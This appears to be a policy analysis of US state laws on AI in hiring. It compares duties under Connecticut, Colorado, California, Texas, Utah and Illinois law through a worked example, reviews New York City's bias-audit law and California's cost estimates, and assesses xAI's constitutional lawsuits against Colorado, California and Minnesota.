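**Layoffs.** Federal law requires large employers to give advance notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, an employer that sends such a notice to Connecticut's Labor Department must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI "or another technological change". The answers may be hard to interpret unless the department's form asks about AI separately, because an employer could answer yes if the layoffs resulted from a new conveyor belt. The section sets no penalty for a wrong answer.

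### What Connecticut kept and gave up

Connecticut dropped the duty of care, the risk programme and the yearly check for discrimination. Its privacy act still provides for impact assessments, opt-outs and reasons for decisions, but only for the people that act protects. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software may therefore be able to ask why, while a rejected job applicant has only the notice she received before the decision.

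The Future of Privacy Forum notes that employers do not have to test for bias but still have strong reasons to do so, and that the 2025 privacy amendments allow companies to use personal data for internal bias testing. Those reasons are strongest for employers that expect a lawsuit. An employer may decide not to test if it thinks its applicants will never notice a pattern of bias.

Supporters of regulation gave up the preventive duties in return for a law that Lamont would sign, with rules on chatbots, synthetic content and whistleblowers. Those rules apply to far fewer companies than SB 2 would have. The act also includes several measures likely to appeal to a governor worried about innovation, such as free-standing AI courses and a plan for a regulatory sandbox. It is harder to show that any one provision was traded for another, since broad bills often collect such measures.

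The legislature postponed some other disputes. A working group must propose legislation on general-purpose models and report by 1 February 2027. From July 2027, the state will run a pilot in which up to five independent organisations verify AI models. A developer can use that verification as evidence when someone sues over an injury or property damage, but not when the attorney general sues.

### Connecticut's act beside Colorado's

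Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* calls the act the most comprehensive state AI law to date. That is fair if measured by the number of subjects covered, but Colorado's 2026 Act covers more kinds of decisions about people and gives them more rights after a decision is made.

| Subject | Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Colorado's 2026 Act | Connecticut is |
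|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment only | Seven areas, including employment | Narrower |
| Part the output must play | Meaningfully alters the outcome | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Probably narrower |
| Notice before the decision | Written notice to each person, with the tool's name and data | Public notice is enough | Broader |
| Rights after the decision | None | Explanation, correction and human review | Narrower |
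| Developer's documents | What the employer needs for its notices | Also known risks, limitations and instructions | Narrower |
| Discrimination claims | Tool is no defence; bias testing can be evidence | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer | Different |
| Chance to cure | Optional, for violations up to the end of 2027 | Usually required, until 2030 | Stricter |
| Companion chatbots | Safety, disclosure and design rules | None; a separate law covers chatbots | Broader |
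| Frontier developers | Whistleblower protection | None | Broader |
| Synthetic content | Provenance data | None | Broader |
| Layoffs | Disclosure to the state | None | Broader |

Connecticut's notice reaches an applicant while she can still ask for an adjustment or add an explanation to her CV, but she doesn't yet know whether the tool will count against her. Colorado's main notice comes after a rejection, so she knows she has something to challenge, but someone else may already have the job.

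## One hiring tool in five states: obligations, costs and compliance

Suppose a furniture company with annual revenue of $40 million hires warehouse staff in Colorado, California, Texas, Utah and Connecticut. In each state, 200 residents apply for ten jobs. A vendor's tool ranks the applicants in each state. The company hires the top ten and rejects the other 190 without anyone opening their files. All 1,000 applicants go through the same process, but their rights depend on the state.

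### What the company owes in each state

The table shows how many duties the company has to applicants once every law is in force. "Up to" marks a right that applicants must exercise themselves.

| State | Start date | Notices before the decision | Explanations after it | Opt-outs | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | 1 public notice | 190, within 30 days | 0 | Up to 190, if commercially reasonable |
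| California | 1 January 2027 | 200 | Up to 200, on request | Up to 200, unless an exception applies | Up to 190, if the company offers appeals instead of opt-outs |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 (ban on intentional discrimination) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utah | 7 May 2025 (disclosure rules for chatbots) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company does not have to give applicants notice in any of the five states until 1 January 2027. Even after October 2027, it will have to explain the tool's role to only 190 of the 950 people it rejects, all 190 in Colorado, unless the others ask.

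In Colorado, writing the 190 explanations is the larger task, though the company could use one template for all of them because the tool played the same part in every rejection. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start date (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

California's rules apply because the company's revenue is above the privacy act's threshold. With $20 million in revenue, the company would be covered only if it met one of the act's other two thresholds.

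The company has three ways to handle California's opt-out. It can let all 200 applicants opt out, offer an appeal to the 190 it rejects, or rely on the exception for hiring tools and offer neither. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that an earlier draft limited this exception to businesses that had evaluated their tool for discrimination and adopted safeguards, steps the final rules no longer require.

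The agency also deleted a duty to notify people of adverse decisions, reasoning that they would already have received the notice before use. As a result, a rejected applicant in California has to ask for the explanation that one in Colorado gets automatically. California also requires the company to write a risk assessment, which the table omits because applicants never see it.

Texas requires nothing here because the company does not intend to discriminate, and Utah requires nothing because the tool does not converse with applicants. If the vendor added an interview chatbot, Utah's duty to answer truthfully might still not help applicants, because the legislature wrote it with customers in mind.

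In Connecticut, the company could send its 200 notices in the automatic emails that confirm applications. To write them, it needs details from the vendor, including how the tool assesses personal data. Fisher Phillips report that the act's framework for developers and deployers took effect on 1 October 2026, a year before employers' notices are due, so the company should have time to get these details.

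### If a recruiter reads every file

Now suppose a trained recruiter reads all 1,000 files, sees each applicant's rank and makes his own decision, though he usually agrees with the tool. At ten minutes a file, this takes about 167 hours.

In California, the tool no longer replaces human decision-making, so the company has no duties under the ADMT rules. It does not have to send the 200 notices or handle opt-outs and access requests.

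The company's obligations in Colorado depend on the attorney general's final rules. Under the interim draft, the company could probably rebut the presumption of material influence if it had good records showing that the recruiter independently analysed each file. It would then owe no explanations, but it might owe all 190 if the recruiter wrote nothing down.

In Connecticut, the company would probably still send all 200 notices, because they are due before the decision, when it cannot yet know whether a low rank will change the recruiter's mind about a particular applicant. Notifying everyone is cheaper than trying to predict this.

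### If all the jobs are in Denver

Suppose instead that the same 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs in Denver, and nobody reads the files. Colorado's 2026 Act also covers people elsewhere who seek opportunities in the state, so the company would have to give 950 explanations, five times as many as before. The 380 rejected Texans and Utahns, who had no right to an explanation when the jobs were in their own states, would now get one and possibly a human review.

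The other states' duties would still apply. California's privacy act protects California residents, so the company would still owe the 200 people there a notice if it does business in the state. Proskauer, another law firm, read Connecticut's act as covering any employer that accepts applications from Connecticut residents. An applicant in Hartford would therefore get Connecticut's notice before the decision and Colorado's explanation after it.

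Colorado residents may also keep their rights when they apply for jobs elsewhere. The Colorado General Assembly defined "consumer" to include a job applicant who lives in Colorado, without specifying where the job must be.

| State's law | Nobody reads the files | Recruiter reads every file | All jobs in Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 190 explanations | Probably 0, with good records | 950 explanations |
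| California | 200 notices | 0 | 200 notices |
| Texas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utah | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connecticut | 200 notices | Probably 200 notices | 200 notices |

The company can therefore reduce its duties by changing how it makes decisions, but moving the jobs mostly adds to them. A Texas company that recruits nationally for one Denver warehouse could have more duties than a company with staff in both Texas and Utah.

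### Illinois: liability for the result

Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act and generally covers any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that an employer breaks the law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. The law also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for such a class. A tool that favours applicants with short commutes could break this rule if it relied on zip codes that closely tracked race.

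Suppose 100 men and 100 women in Illinois apply to the furniture company, and it hires seven men and three women. The selection rates are 7% and 3%, a ratio of 0.43, which is far below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. In Texas, this gap would not be enough to prove a violation of HB 149. In Illinois, the applicants would not have to prove intent, but they would need better evidence, because with only ten hires, an unbiased tool would produce a gap at least this wide about a third of the time.

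The evidence would be much stronger if the company found the same split in all six states. It would then have hired 42 men and 18 women from equal pools, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But none of the six states requires the company to pool its results, and an applicant who sees only her own rejection cannot pool them herself.

Illinois also requires employers to give notice that they use AI. The law refers to notifying employees, so it may not cover applicants, but it would make little sense to tell only current employees about a hiring tool. A cautious company would notify all 200 applicants. Having a recruiter read every file might not remove this duty, because the duty depends on whether the company uses AI for a covered purpose.

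The legislature left the content and timing of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department published draft rules that would require much more than a sentence saying the employer uses AI, and it scheduled a hearing. According to Cunningham and Witt, it had postponed the rulemaking as of 16 June 2026. Employers have therefore had to give notice since January without final rules on how to do it.

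### One procedure for six states

The company might prefer to treat all 1,200 applicants alike. A single procedure would need:

- an individual written notice, given before the company collects an applicant's data, that names the tool and explains its purpose, its data and their sources, how the company uses the ranking, whom to contact and how to appeal;
- an explanation to everyone rejected, within 30 days;
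- on request, the applicant's rank, the logic behind it and the data used, with a way to correct errors;
- an appeal to a trained person who can change the decision and who reads the file and anything the applicant adds;
- records that the company keeps for at least four years;
- California's risk assessment.

The company should also compare selection rates by sex and race. No law in the six states directly requires this, but Illinois makes the company liable for discriminatory results, and the comparison could help it defend a discrimination claim in California or Connecticut.

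An appeal that meets Colorado's standards could also replace California's opt-out. But Colorado lets a company refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, while California's exception for appeals makes no such allowance. So a company that refused appeals because of cost would have to offer Californians an opt-out or prove that its tool qualifies for the hiring exception.

Other procedures that work in one state would also fail elsewhere:

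| What the company does | Where it is enough | Where it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a link saying that it uses the tool | Colorado, before a decision | Connecticut | Each applicant must get a written notice with details |
| Sends Connecticut's notice and nothing else | Connecticut | California | The notice need not mention opt-outs, appeals or access |
| Explains decisions only on request | California | Colorado | Every rejected applicant must get an explanation |
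| Has a recruiter read every file | California | Connecticut and probably Illinois | The company may still owe notices |
| Avoids intentional discrimination | Texas | Illinois | The company is liable for discriminatory effects |

Some of these differences result from late political compromises. Cunningham and Witt note that an earlier version of Connecticut's bill would have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision and to tell people about a right to opt out. With those provisions, one set of documents would have come much closer to meeting both Connecticut's and California's requirements.

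### What New York City's law achieved

All these duties depend on employers recognising that a law covers them and obeying it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain hiring or promotion tools must have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

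Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates. The students and researchers found bias audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

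These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may have used no such tools and the city's rules let many others conclude that they were exempt. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

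The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent after an application. But their difficulty in finding documents is still useful evidence, because a real applicant would probably give up sooner than a trained student with half an hour to spend on one website.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer in *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may not rank or reject anyone, so comparing the two figures overstates the gap. Two of the six team members were from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on algorithmic discrimination, and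 the rest were from universities. The team published its data and code, so others can check the count.

The published audits look reassuring, but employers may have withheld the bad ones. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios comparing groups' selection or scoring rates, and only nine were below 0.8. However, several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, since it could help someone sue for discrimination, and that could cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

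The required statistics can also miss bias in who gets hired. Gerchick and colleagues explain that for a tool that scores people, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median. If 50 of the furniture company's 100 male applicants and 50 of its 100 female applicants score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, yet all ten people the company hires could be men. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once the researchers accounted for applicants whose sex or race the employer had not recorded.

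In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

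The city received very few complaints, and Cunningham and Witt report that it did not check whether its complaint system was working. The helpline tests suggest that some complaints may have got lost. But many applicants probably saw nothing to complain about, because they did not know whether a tool had ranked them or whether the law covered it.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. DLA Piper and Cunningham and Witt both expect stricter enforcement, though both predictions come from law firms that sell compliance advice and have some interest in making them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

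One of the main faults of New York's law is that applicants have to search a website for an audit. Colorado's explanation and Connecticut's notice should come directly to them. Both states also cover a broader range of tools on paper, since neither requires a tool's output to outweigh every other factor.

But employers in both states will still be the first to decide whether the law applies to them. Compliance will be even harder for outside researchers to study than under Local Law 144, because they can check websites for notices but cannot count private letters. Null compliance will therefore probably be a problem in Colorado too, unless the attorney general demands companies' records without waiting for complaints. New York's experience is a strong reason to do so, but the office has very little money for it.

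### What the cost estimates measure

California has produced the most detailed official estimate of what such rules cost business. Behnke, Chang and colleagues assessed the privacy agency's draft rules in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (August 2024). The economists, from the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University, Sacramento, prepared the assessment for the agency. According to the California Department of Finance's summary (2024), 52,326 businesses would face direct costs totaling $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year after that.

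The agency later estimated that its original proposal would have cost $9.725 billion over ten years and that the narrower final rules would cost $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). These estimates do not show that narrowing the rules on automated decisions halved their cost.

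All the figures cover automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits together. In its statement of reasons, the agency attributes the fall partly to covering fewer businesses and requiring less of them. But it also cites a changed assumption about how much cybersecurity work companies already do, which would have lowered the estimate even if the rules had stayed the same. The agency also cut the estimated hours needed for a cybersecurity audit by 25%, based on its own "knowledge and expertise". That cut may be right, but the agency making it also wanted to adopt the rules.

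The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, estimates that a typical business would pay between $6,058 and $65,312 at the start and $20,431 a year for ten years. For the furniture company, the yearly cost would be about 0.05% of revenue. Even the highest initial cost plus a year's running costs would be about 0.2%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the statewide total. Dividing $4.8 billion by 52,326 businesses gives about $92,000 each over ten years, less than half of what a typical business would pay at $20,431 a year. The most likely explanation is that many businesses have only some of the duties, in which case the "typical" figure is higher than what most of them would pay.

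The form also lists a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the rules the agency adopted. The agency may have updated the estimate for its own rules but not the one for the alternative. Whatever the reason, the comparison doesn't help determine whether weaker rules would have been cheaper.

CalChamber called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and pointed to the job losses it predicted. The form predicts 92,000 lost jobs in 2028, but also 358,000 new ones in 2037. Its estimate of benefits, $282 billion over ten years, is based on a reduction in cybercrime and doesn't measure whether applicants gain from notices or appeals. The chamber represents businesses that would pay for compliance, but its criticism is fair. The inconsistencies make the estimates of both costs and benefits doubtful.

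Colorado's $46,190 appropriation covers the state's costs but not the furniture company's time or legal fees. It is therefore not evidence that the 2026 Act is cheap for employers, and it cannot be compared with California's estimate.

### Whether the patchwork itself is costly

Employers often say that the differences between state laws cost them money. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, describes the laws on AI in employment as "an increasingly inconsistent state-level patchwork". The worked example shows that the laws are inconsistent. But California's estimates cannot show what the inconsistency costs, because they measure the cost of one state's rules. A company would have to pay much of that cost even if every state adopted the same rules.

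The example gives a rough idea of the extra work if the company uses the single procedure for all 1,200 applicants in the six states. It would send 1,140 explanations instead of the 190 the law requires, but the extra 950 would use the same template. If one in ten rejected applicants appealed, the company would handle 114 appeals instead of the 38 it would expect in Colorado and California. At ten minutes each, the appeals would take 19 hours instead of a little over six. If Colorado's final rules require a written justification for each review, half an hour might be more realistic, and the total would be 57 hours.

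That is a modest amount of work for a company of this size. A large retailer with 50,000 rejected applicants would spend far more time on appeals but also save far more by using the tool.

A company can also stop using the tool in states where the duties cost more than it saves. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done this for jobs in New York City. If the furniture company did the same in Colorado and California, it would have to read 400 files, which would take about 67 hours. Leaving aside any loss in the quality of its hiring, the company should be willing to spend no more than the cost of those hours on the two states' duties to applicants. Applicants might prefer this outcome, though a human reader can be biased too.

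Legal advice probably costs more than sending letters, because the company has to learn what each state requires and check again when the rules change. Some of this cost comes from unfinished rules, and the company would face it even if it hired in only one state. It cannot finalize its Illinois notice while the rulemaking there is on hold. It also cannot be sure how a recruiter's reading affects its duties in Colorado until the attorney general publishes final rules.

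Costs like these burden small companies most. The estimate on California's form is $16,377 a year for a small business, about 80% of the estimate for a typical business, even though the small business may have far less revenue. The figures have all the weaknesses described above, but the pattern is plausible because a company with 20 applicants needs much the same legal advice as one with 200. The patchwork argument is therefore more convincing for small employers that recruit across state lines than for large companies that can spread the cost over thousands of applicants.

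States can reduce the duplication without adopting identical laws. California's rules let a business reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another state if it adds whatever is missing, and they include an example based on Colorado's privacy regulations. Colorado's attorney general and the Illinois department could likewise accept a notice that an employer wrote for Connecticut or California, with a short supplement for anything it left out.

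## Constitutional challenges: xAI v. Weiser and related cases

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. Judges in California and Minnesota refused to block those states' laws while the cases continue. But in Colorado, xAI obtained an order by agreement that stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or its replacement until a judge rules on a request that xAI has apparently not yet made.

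### Did the duty of care regulate speech?

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, contains six claims against the 2024 Act. All of them concern developers' duties, because xAI did not consider itself a deployer.

The main claim relies on the First Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to express a message they reject. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

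xAI argued that its choices in training Grok are a form of expression, as a video game designer's choices are. To meet the duty of care, it said, it would have to re-weight Grok's training data or add guardrails, and Grok's answers would then reflect Colorado's views on fairness. It also argued that users have a right to receive the unaltered answers, and that the Act singled out certain subjects, since it covered output about job applications but not about protein folding.

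Colorado's best reply is that discrimination law regulates conduct, even when the conduct involves words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct rather than speech. A CV score that decides who gets an interview is much closer to a hiring decision than to an opinion in a public debate. xAI's argument is stronger for a chatbot that writes a long assessment of each candidate.

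But xAI probably did not have to retrain Grok. The duty covered only intended and contracted uses, so xAI could have told customers not to use Grok for consequential decisions. Its consumer terms already prohibited such use, but its enterprise terms did not expressly do so, and xAI said it was gaining customers who would use Grok for lending, insurance and housing decisions.

### Compelled disclosure

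xAI made a separate First Amendment claim against the documents that developers had to write. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case from 1985 on lawyers' advertising, a state can more easily require a business to disclose facts about what it sells if the facts are uncontroversial.

xAI argued that this easier test did not apply, because the documents did not advertise anything and because people disagree about what counts as algorithmic discrimination. It has a point about the disagreement. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness, and a developer describing its efforts would have to choose among them. xAI added that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results, which would not force anyone to speak.

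The state could answer that most of these documents go to business customers and explain how to use a product safely. xAI's own list of disclosures that courts have accepted as factual includes instructions for safe use. This argument is weaker for the public statement developers had to make about how they managed discrimination risks.

### Pork Producers and effects in other states

The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses. xAI complained that the Act regulated events in other states, not that it favoured Colorado businesses.

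xAI gave the example of a health-care company with no office in Colorado that uses Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Colorado resident. The Act protected Colorado residents without saying where the decision had to take place, so xAI might have been liable for a decision made entirely elsewhere.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, so farmers in other states had to change their barns or stop supplying California. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

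xAI relied on a footnote in that decision, which distinguishes laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". This does not describe xAI well, because it acknowledged in the same complaint that it does business in Colorado and has many users there. Its best support is a 2022 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law that covered bullion traders' deals with Minnesotans anywhere in the world. The example of the visiting patient is a fair objection too, but a court could forbid that use of the Act and leave the rest in force.

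xAI also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. It argued that it would have to change Grok nationwide to prevent a harm for which the legislature had made no findings. In *Pork Producers*, most justices kept the *Pike* test, but a 5–4 majority rejected the producers' claim under it. xAI's claim has a similar weakness, since a high cost to one company, or even to several, is not necessarily a burden on interstate commerce.

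### Vagueness

A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complained that the Act did not define "reasonable care" and asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.

The second term was unclear. But negligence law has used "reasonable care" for generations, and courts accept more uncertainty in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech, so the vagueness claim depended partly on the speech claim.

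### Equal protection and the Justice Department

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone equal protection of the laws. A state that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, even if it intends to help a disadvantaged group. xAI objected to the Act's exception for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It argued that a developer could escape the duty of care by building a system that favoured certain groups, but not by building a neutral one.

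The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, four months after President Trump criticised Colorado's law in an executive order. The court agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case that its attorney general certifies as important to the public.

The department made only equal-protection arguments. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes two. The first, similar to xAI's, was that the diversity exception authorised discrimination. The second was that the Act compelled discrimination, because a company liable for statistical disparities would adjust its system by race or sex to remove them, and helping one group harms another where places are limited.

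The argument about compulsion has some support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters, most of them white, after New Haven threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The Court held that an employer may not take such a race-based step merely because it fears a disparate-impact suit, but must have strong evidence that it would lose one.

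But a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race or sex. If the software firm stopped its CV tool from penalising gaps in employment, men with gaps would benefit as well as women. The 2024 Act also covered only "unlawful" disparities, so an employer could still use a method that was necessary for the job. A trial judge would probably hesitate to rule that a duty to avoid unjustified disparities is itself unconstitutional, because that would also endanger the disparate-impact rules in federal employment law.

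The diversity exception was easier to attack because its wording expressly favoured one purpose. Colorado could have replied that the exception covered only widening an applicant pool and left other discrimination laws in place, but the exception was still probably the part of the Act most likely to fail.

### What the order of 27 April forbids

Three days after the department joined, the court made the parties' agreement an order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Attorney General Phil Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 Act or any replacement enacted in that session, so it also covers the 2026 Act.

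The protection lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order required xAI to file that request within 28 days of the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it.

This sentence can be read two ways. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) and HR Dive (2026), either final rules or new legislation would start the 28 days. On that reading, xAI's motion would have been due by 11 June, because Governor Jared Polis signed the 2026 Act on 14 May. But *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) ties the deadline to rulemaking. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, likewise reported that the 28 days would start only after final rules,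 whatever the legislature passed.

The rulemaking interpretation is more convincing because agencies adopt rules, whereas the same order describes legislation as "enacted". The parties have also behaved as if no deadline has passed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, shows no motion from xAI and no complaint from Weiser about a missed deadline. Its latest entries concern a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. The final rules are apparently still pending, so the motion is probably not due yet.

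### What happens on 1 January 2027

The order does not postpone the 2026 Act. Companies must still send notices and offer reviews from 1 January, but the attorney general probably cannot punish early violations.

Suppose Weiser adopts final rules on 15 December. xAI would have until 12 January to file its motion. If the court ruled on 31 March, the order would block enforcement over violations up to 14 April. A hospital chain that sent no notices in February would be safe from enforcement over that failure even after April, because the order applies according to when the violation occurred. If the court had refused the injunction, enforcement could begin for notices the chain failed to send after 14 April.

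The order will apply to Weiser's successor because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity. If xAI never files, the order has no end date, and the attorney general would have to ask the court to lift it.

Accounts also differ on whom the order protects. Cooper and colleagues described a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI, while Bloomberg Government reported that the state would not enforce the law at all until the court ruled. The order's text supports Bloomberg Government's account, because it forbids enforcement over "alleged violations" without limiting these to violations by xAI.

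A stay this broad is unusual. xAI had asked only for an injunction protecting itself, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people outside a case. But Weiser joined the request for this order, so he would find it hard to ignore its wording. He or his successor could ask the court to narrow it. The order gives companies other than xAI good reason not to expect an investigation in January. Ignoring the Act would still be unwise, especially since the order does not stop rejected applicants from bringing discrimination claims under other laws.

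### What is left of the case against Colorado

The 2026 Act removed most of the provisions that xAI challenged. Courts do not usually block a repealed law, so xAI will need to amend its complaint.

| xAI's claim | Target in the 2024 Act | What remains in the 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forced changes to Grok's speech | Duty of care | Very little |
| Compelled disclosure | Documents and public statements about discrimination | Documents for deployers on uses, data and known risks |
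| Regulation of other states | Decisions about Colorado residents anywhere | Apparently the same reach |
| Excessive burden on commerce | Cost of retraining Grok | Cost of documents and records |
| Vagueness | "Reasonable care", "historical discrimination" | "Materially influence", which the rules will define further |
| Equal protection | Diversity exception | Almost nothing |

The disclosure claim is probably the most likely to matter. xAI cited *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision by the same district court, to argue that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes companies disclose their products' risks. But the 2026 Act no longer requires developers to describe how they deal with algorithmic discrimination. A list of a tool's intended uses and data categories looks much more like the uncontroversial facts that states can require companies to disclose under *Zauderer*.

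The out-of-state claim also survives, although it may help only in unusual cases, such as that of the visiting patient. The 2026 Act also protects people outside Colorado who apply for jobs there, but those decisions have an obvious connection to the state.

xAI could argue that the new rules on dividing liability still put pressure on it to change Grok, because they confirm that a developer can be liable for discrimination. That would really be an attack on the older discrimination laws that create the liability. It may also have trouble showing that the Act harms it much. The consumer version of Grok probably qualifies for the exclusion for general-purpose chatbots, leaving mainly the enterprise products.

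The Justice Department has even fewer grounds for its challenge, since the 2026 Act contains neither the duty the department called compelled discrimination nor the exception it called authorised discrimination. The department joined the case under a law that applies to equal-protection disputes, so it might have no basis for staying if xAI drops its equal-protection claim.

### California and Minnesota

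To get a preliminary injunction, a company generally has to show that it is likely to win the case and that without the injunction it will suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. xAI failed different parts of this test in California and Minnesota.

| | California | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
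| Law | AB 2013, on training data | 2024 Act | HF 1606, on nudification |
| xAI sued | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Preliminary injunction | Denied in March 2026 | No motion by 16 November | Denied on 4 September 2026 |
| Main reason | xAI had not shown it was likely to win | None; the parties agreed to a stay | xAI had not shown irreparable harm |
| Appeal | Argued on 18 November | None | Filed on 4 September |

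xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP. It argued that the law compelled speech and was vague, and that revealing trade secrets would destroy its property.

The judge refused the injunction because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). To avoid the same result in the Colorado case, xAI will need to show which documents the Act requires it to write about Grok and what harm they would do.

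On appeal, the parties disagree about which First Amendment test applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the trial judge used an intermediate test, while xAI wants strict scrutiny. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general replied that a summary helps consumers choose between products and is "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported the state on this claim, arguing that governments need room to require accurate information about commercial products.

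xAI has a useful precedent in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. But those reports asked companies to take positions on disputed subjects. AB 2013 mostly asks for facts about data, so the trial judge's approach seems more likely to survive.

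The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Its ruling will not bind courts in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit, but they may find it persuasive. Transformer warns that if the court applies strict scrutiny and rejects AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. The disclosure duties in SB 53, California's frontier-developer law, would be among the more obvious targets.

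Minnesota's HF 1606 bans technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to images of people. Legislators passed it 197 to 1. Each violation carries a $500,000 penalty, and TechSpot reports xAI's objections that 100,000 such images would cost a company $50 billion and that the ban might cover harmless pictures of shirtless men. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI.

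The objection about breadth is not frivolous. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) also considered the law too broad, though it shows little sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps. Minnesota answered that because xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it, xAI had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweighed its valid ones.

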